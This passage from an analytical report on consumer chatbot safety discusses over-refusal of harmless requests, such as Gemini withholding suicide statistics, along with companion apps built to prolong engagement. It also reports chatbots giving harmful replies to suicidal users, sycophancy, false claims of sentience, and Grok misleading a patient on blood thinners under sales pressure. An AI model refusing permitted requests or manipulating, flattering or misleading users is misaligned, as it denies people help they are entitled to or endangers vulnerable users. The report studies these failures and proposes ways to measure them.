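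Grief alone doesn't prove dependence, though. People mourn pets, and nobody concludes that they should never have had one. In a Reddit community for people with AI partners, members grieved the change to GPT-5 but also shared practical advice on recreating a companion with custom instructions (*My Boyfriend is AI*, 2025). People also have ordinary reasons to complain about losing a model. Blake (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users called the loss of that model "painful" and considered its replacement inferior.

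Researchers would need to know how people lived before losing GPT-4o and how they were doing several months later to tell dependence from ordinary loss. Someone who had stopped seeing friends and felt better six months after losing it was probably too dependent on it, while someone who had a full life and simply missed it probably wasn't. The Reddit studies can't distinguish these people because they don't follow individuals.

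GPT-4o's poor results in *DelusionEval* gave OpenAI a good safety reason to retire it. But users' dependence on a companion is a poor reason to remove it overnight, because the most dependent users are likely to suffer the most. A company retiring a companion would do better to give notice, let people save their conversations and direct anyone who is struggling to human help.

### Refusing harmless requests

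A nurse may need to know which drug combinations are lethal, a novelist may need to write a convincing abuser, and a patient may want a frank opinion about a treatment's side effects. Refusing all of these requests insults many people while protecting few. Gemini over-refused in this way when it would not give even basic suicide statistics.

Suppose 10,000 people ask how much paracetamol is dangerous, and 50 of them are thinking of harming themselves. A refusal withholds the answer from those 50, who may find it elsewhere, and from 9,950 others, including a parent whose toddler has just opened the medicine cabinet. The case for refusing is that one death is far worse than thousands of inconvenienced users. But the chatbot could instead give the safe daily limit, explain that an overdose needs urgent treatment even before symptoms appear, and ask what has happened. That reply would help the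 parent and might also help someone thinking of self-harm.

According to Techzine, OpenAI said its newer models addressed "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", but it did not say how often these occurred. Recent figures for needless refusals by consumer chatbots are scarce. *DelusionEval* counted refusals, but only in harmful conversations, where refusing was often right.

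The lack of figures matters because companies tend to improve what they measure. A model that refused everything could get a perfect score on the main safety tests in OpenAI's system cards. Companies could test more fairly by pairing each dangerous request with a similarly worded harmless one and publishing the failure rates for both.

### Laxer apps and the privacy cost of age checks

Strict rules may also send people to worse products, and there is some evidence that people move when they lose access to a chatbot. Small developers recruited teenagers who had lost access to Character.AI. Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed, in which many tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. Before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, some users began building their own versions of it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building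 DIY versions*, 2026). They could do so because OpenAI still offered the model to developers, but that access ends on 14 January 2027 (Digital Matters, *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*, 2026).

Some campaigners want a more permanent solution. In October 2026, one proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. People could then run the model without any of OpenAI's filters.

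None of this shows how many people switch products or whether they end up less safe. One person in Lai's sample was thinking of switching to Gemini, which isn't a lax product. Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives, though people who had already left would have had less reason to post.

Even if some people leave, a restriction can still reduce total harm. Suppose a new rule halves the risk for everyone who stays, while the laxer app is three times as risky as the original product was. If a share *q* of users move, the average risk compared with the original is

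0.5(1 − *q*) + 3*q*

This is below 1 as long as fewer than 20% of users move. The limit would be lower if the most vulnerable people were the most likely to leave, which is plausible because they may be the most attached. A company could estimate *q* by introducing a restriction in one country first and surveying people who stopped using the product.

Age checks also reduce privacy, including for adults whom an age-prediction system mistakes for teenagers. Ambrose objects to them for this reason, citing a risk rather than measured harm. The risk is greater for a companion app than for most websites because a leak could connect someone's legal name to their sexual fantasies or suicidal thoughts. The dispute over Character.AI's user data in bankruptcy shows that customers can't be sure who will hold their conversations in a few years. Checks that confirm only that a person is over 18, and pass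 no name to the chatbot company, would lower this risk.

### Freedom over content without manipulation

A company can relax its content limits for adults and still keep firm rules on manipulation. Much of the conflict between liberty and protection disappears once it separates what a chatbot may say from how the chatbot treats the user's decisions. A chatbot can write an explicit story and still respect the user's choice to stop when they say goodnight, while a study companion with no sexual content fails to respect that choice if it pressures the user to stay.

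| What an adult could choose | Protection the company could keep |
|---|---|
| Explicit stories | The chatbot accepts a goodbye the first time |
| A romantic companion | The company doesn't reward time spent or send messages pretending that the companion is lonely |
| A cruel or violent character | The chatbot leaves the story, or changes its course, if the user describes a real crisis |
| Frank information about drugs | The reply includes the dangers and what to do in an emergency |
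| An older model with a familiar style | The company gives notice and a way to save conversations before retiring it |

In October 2025, Altman promised that OpenAI would allow erotica but keep its protections for mental health. Such protections seem practical, since Flourish already lets users leave without pleading with them to stay. Flourish doesn't offer erotica, but offering it doesn't require a chatbot to argue with users who want to leave.

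The separation is harder to maintain when the user asks for the manipulation. Someone may want a jealous vampire who pleads with them to stay as part of the fiction. The app could allow this within the story but treat "I have to go to work" as a message from the user rather than their character. This will sometimes go wrong, but interrupting the story unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than keeping someone from leaving.

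Intimacy is even harder to address. OpenAI's well-being council objected to erotica partly because it might make users emotionally dependent, which could happen even if the chatbot never pleaded with them. Warmth poses the same problem because it makes people both feel heard and use a chatbot more. A company can't remove that risk without removing what people came for, but it can let adults set their own limits. Someone who decides to stop at 11 each night has also made a choice, and the app could enforce it even when they later want to continue, unless they need urgent help.

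## Whether commercial incentives explain the differences

Critics of chatbot companies often blame weak safeguards on the money to be made from long conversations. This explanation is worth testing only if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. It makes two:

- Products that earn more from longer use should have weaker safeguards than products that earn less from it.
- A product's safeguards should weaken when its income from longer use grows.

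### The prediction across six products

MIRROR-Eval provides the best available data for comparing products because Liao and colleagues tested all six with the same simulated suicidal users. The harm rate below is the share of conversations with five or more harmful flags.

| Product | Main sources of money | Stated purpose | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (average of three characters) | Subscriptions and ads, in nearly equal parts | Entertainment | 88.1% |
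| Grok | Subscriptions and support from its owner, SpaceX | "Maximally truth-seeking" assistant | 82.5% |
| Replika | Subscriptions | Companionship | 76.7% |
| Gemini | Google's advertising business, subscriptions | General-purpose help | 35.8% |
| ChatGPT | Subscriptions, business sales, some ads | General-purpose help | 16.7% |
| Claude | Business sales, subscriptions | General-purpose help | 10.0% |

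Character.AI and Claude fit the prediction. Character.AI, which got almost half its peak revenue from ads, had the highest harm rate, and Claude, which has no ads, had the lowest. But even Character.AI fits only loosely, because an extra message from a free user probably cost the company more than that message brought in from ads.

How users pay doesn't by itself explain Replika's harm rate, which was more than seven times Claude's. Replika's subscribers pay the same however much they chat, so long conversations only add to its costs. It could still have a commercial incentive to encourage attachment, which plausibly keeps people renewing. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on renewals, but attachment probably matters more to someone paying for an AI girlfriend than to someone paying for help with code. In that case, the commercial explanation depends on what the product is for as well as how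 people pay for it.

Gemini's results don't fit the prediction, however one counts Google's income. If a company's overall dependence on advertising weakens its safeguards, Gemini should be the worst of the assistants, but it did far better than Grok. If only ads inside the chatbot matter, Gemini should do at least as well as ChatGPT, but its harm rate was twice as high. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) complicates this slightly by reporting that both Google and OpenAI have put advertising into generative AI products. ChatGPT's low rate is weaker evidence against the prediction, because OpenAI doesn't show ads near conversations about mental health.

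Grok is hard to classify because it is unclear how much xAI earns from longer use. A company can also want more use without earning anything from it, if growth impresses investors. Counting that motive as a commercial incentive would help explain both Grok and Character.AI, but it would also make the explanation harder to refute, since nearly every chatbot company wants to impress investors.

### Role-play and entertainment

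The six products' results correspond more closely to their purpose than to their revenue. Both companion apps did badly, and of the four assistants, all but Grok did much better. An obvious reason is that instructions to stay in character can conflict with suddenly referring a user to a crisis line.

But some models in *CompanionSafe* played companions with few unsafe replies, so the role doesn't make failure inevitable. Character.AI's best friend, therapist and bully all ran on the same model, PipQueak 2, and their harm rates were within eight points of each other. The type of character probably mattered less than what the three shared, such as the model and the platform's filters.

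A product's purpose also depends partly on money. Character.AI markets itself as an "AI entertainment company" and has sent users emails from new characters to draw them back, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). A company may choose to sell entertainment or romance because people will pay for it. If so, comparing only products with the same purpose would hide part of the effect of commercial incentives, while ignoring purpose would exaggerate it.

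### What Elon Musk wanted from Grok

Grok's safeguards may be weak because its owner wanted them to be. Elon Musk accused OpenAI of building "woke AI" and promised that Grok would give unfiltered answers, according to Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025). In early 2026, a former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, as summarised in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. If the former employee is right, Musk might have loosened Grok's rules even if doing so attracted no users.

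There is also good evidence of a commercial motive at xAI. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report that Musk spent much more time at the company after leaving his government post in May 2025. He repeatedly promoted in meetings a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. The company instructed Ani, its anime companion, to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". It instructed another companion to bring up a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled.

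Those instructions can't directly explain Grok's result in MIRROR-Eval, which tested Grok's default mode, but they do show that xAI designed some of its characters to hold people's attention. Sexual content also attracted users. Two recent xAI employees estimated that pornography, adult role-play and similar uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic, according to a report in The Information quoted by Gruber (2026).

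Musk's dislike of restrictions and his wish for more users both favoured looser rules, so Grok's record can't show which mattered more. A decision where the two conflicted, such as keeping a loose rule that was driving users away, would be more informative. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous former employees, some of whom may have left on bad terms. Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to improve "speed of execution".

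### Safety staff and expertise

xAI had few people working on safety. Siddiqui and colleagues put its AI safety team at two or three for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI. Herald Business reports about six late that year and fewer since. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Another former engineer, Devin Kim, is suing xAI, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers the case). After the image scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff.

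In December 2025, Aaronson and Moreno found a self-harm policy on the websites of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek but not on xAI's (*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, 2026). When they asked Grok 4 what it did if a user was in danger, it described a crisis protocol that it said it followed "every single time". Grok 4.3 fell far short of that standard in MIRROR-Eval in 2026.

The broadest comparison of companies' safety work is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI an F. The index reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, though xAI didn't return the survey that asked companies about their teams.

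These grades are only partly about how chatbots treat people in distress. They also cover whistleblowing policies, military contracts and plans for controlling far more powerful AI. The experts knew about Grok's sexualised images and the lawsuits against OpenAI, so the grades partly reflect the harms the grades would be used to explain. The index doesn't grade Character.AI or Replika.

The number of safety staff doesn't fully explain the differences. Character.AI told eSafety that it had 37 trust and safety staff, far more than xAI's reported safety team, but it did worse in MIRROR-Eval. Moderators who remove characters after complaints may do little to change how a model answers a suicidal user. A small team may also be a result of commercial priorities, since hiring costs money.

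### Model quality and users

When users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, Grok fully recognised the risk in every conversation, yet 65% of those conversations still had five or more harmful flags. So the main problem with Grok can't be that the model is too weak to notice when someone is in danger.

Model quality may explain more of Character.AI's result. Its characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% once the user had a plan. The company had been cutting its computing costs and adapting other developers' models, which may have left it with a less capable one. That would also be a commercial cause, but it would stem from a shortage of money rather than a reward for long conversations, and banning ads would worsen the shortage.

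Differences between users can't directly explain these results, because every product was tested with the same six simulated users, but they could have an indirect effect through training data. Character.AI fine-tuned its models on its own users' conversations, and a model trained on years of dramatic role-play may respond to a real crisis as if it were fiction.

### An experiment with sales instructions

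In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) isolated the effect of a commercial motive by varying how strongly the system prompt pushed a model to sell. Eight models acted as sales assistants in 32 situations, such as selling supplements to someone with diabetes. The prompts ranged from one with no sales goal to one that made revenue "the only metric" and barred the model from mentioning anything that might put the customer off. Another model played the customer, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the harm from 1 to 10.

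With no sales goal, the average score was 1.08, close to the minimum. Under the most extreme pressure, six of the eight models had severe failures (scores of 7 or more) in 17% to 41% of conversations. Grok 4.1, for example, told a customer taking blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. But Claude Opus 4.5 had no severe failures, and GPT-5.2 had them in only 2% of conversations. Claude was judging itself, though human scores agreed closely with the scores it gave.

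The four large American companies come in the same order in this experiment, the AI Safety Index and MIRROR-Eval:

| Company | Index score, out of 4.3 | Severe failures under extreme sales pressure | Harm rate in MIRROR-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0% | 10.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2% | 16.7% |
| Google | 2.01 | 32% | 35.8% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 41% | 82.5% |

Two random rankings of four companies would match one time in 24, so the agreement is suggestive but not conclusive, especially since the tests used different versions of the models. It points to something lasting about each company, such as its expertise or priorities, that affects very different kinds of conversation.

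The experiment also shows that a commercial instruction can cause harm and that training can largely prevent it, so incentives alone don't determine how a chatbot behaves. But the experiment tested pressure to make a sale. An instruction to keep a lonely user talking might be harder to resist because it conflicts less obviously with the user's interests.

Commercial incentives could also explain why some models are safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which businesses that build on a rented AI model bear some of the cost when it fails, so they will pay more for a safer one. In this analysis, competition between those businesses generally leads the supplier to invest more in safety. This could apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell to businesses, but nobody has tested whether this incentive improves their replies to distressed consumers.

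### Events that changed one thing at a time

Comparing a product with an earlier version of itself avoids many of these problems, since its purpose and owner usually stay the same. Four changes almost allow this comparison, but none has the safety measurements needed.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is good evidence that selecting for engagement can make replies worse. But it isn't evidence that safeguards weaken as income from engagement grows, because OpenAI earned money the same way before and after. The company also made several training changes at once, and there are no comparable sycophancy scores from before and after the update.

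OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026, which allows a better test because it changed what the company earns from some users but not others. Researchers could have sent the same conversations through free and ad-free accounts before and after the change, but no one has published such a test.

OpenAI's own scores provide only weak evidence about whether ads affect safety. In August 2026, scores on long simulated conversations about self-harm fell slightly less for GPT-5.6 Luna, which free users appear to get, than for Sol. If ads had caused the decline, Luna's score would probably have fallen more than Sol's. But OpenAI had already introduced ads by June, and the two models may share much of their training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its standard launch tests now include simulated conversations of this kind, so later comparisons should be easier.

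Advertising could also improve safety by paying for better models. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), limiting ads reduces annoyance but gives the company less reason to invest in quality. Safeguards could therefore improve after a company introduces ads, even if ads also encourage it to prolong conversations.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s tests the prediction less directly because it removed a group of users without changing what the company earned when an adult chatted for longer. No one has published a measurement of teenagers' safety before and after the ban. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* includes users' complaints about age restrictions on companion apps. Some objected to losing emotional and creative support, and one stopped using a platform that asked for face verification. These complaints show why people might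 leave, but they don't show whether people were safer after leaving.

Character.AI's advertising growth could have provided a better test of the commercial explanation. Its monthly ad revenue rose fivefold in 13 months, and if the explanation is right, safeguards should have weakened over that period. A team could have checked this by running the same conversations at the beginning and end. Instead, different teams tested the app at different times, each with its own simulated users and scoring rules, so their results are not directly comparable.

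### Data that would identify the cause

Chatbot companies already run experiments that could settle much of this question. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta compared each new model with the existing one for seven days on randomly chosen users. Seven of eight new models increased engagement, and one raised Meta's measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) uses 489 comparisons from 27 randomised experiments on a Meta assistant to develop a tool that predicts which versions will increase engagement, partly from whether users are likely to return within six hours. Meta used the tool to help choose between models and system prompts.

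The main results of both papers are about engagement. To test the commercial explanation, a company would also need to record how each version of its chatbot responded to users in distress, ideally with clinicians checking a sample of the replies. It could then see whether the versions that kept the most users also gave the most harmful replies.

Commercial incentives may conflict with safety. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also lasted over 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. However, people who were already attached may both invite such replies and keep chatting. Randomly assigning users to chatbot versions that differ in how readily they give these replies would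 test whether the replies themselves prolong conversations.

Even a clear conflict between engagement and safety wouldn't show that money caused a company to accept weaker safeguards. Researchers would also need to know which versions the company released, including when one version kept more users and another was safer. It would be strong evidence for the commercial explanation if companies that earned more from longer use chose the safer version less often, and if they chose it even less often as that income grew. Showing ads to only half of a company's users wouldn't test this explanation, because both halves would be using a model that the company had trained under the same incentives.

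These experiments would have to be large. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a seriously harmful reply, a company would need about 430,000 conversations with each version to reliably detect a 20% increase in that rate. Meta or OpenAI could manage that easily, but the maker of a small companion app couldn't. Dependence would take longer to measure, because a seven-day test ends before most of it develops. The company would have to survey people months later, including those who had stopped using the product.

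Companies have little reason to publish such results, but courts and regulators may be able to obtain them. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents in the case, the most useful ones to request would be the test results for both the versions it released and those it rejected.
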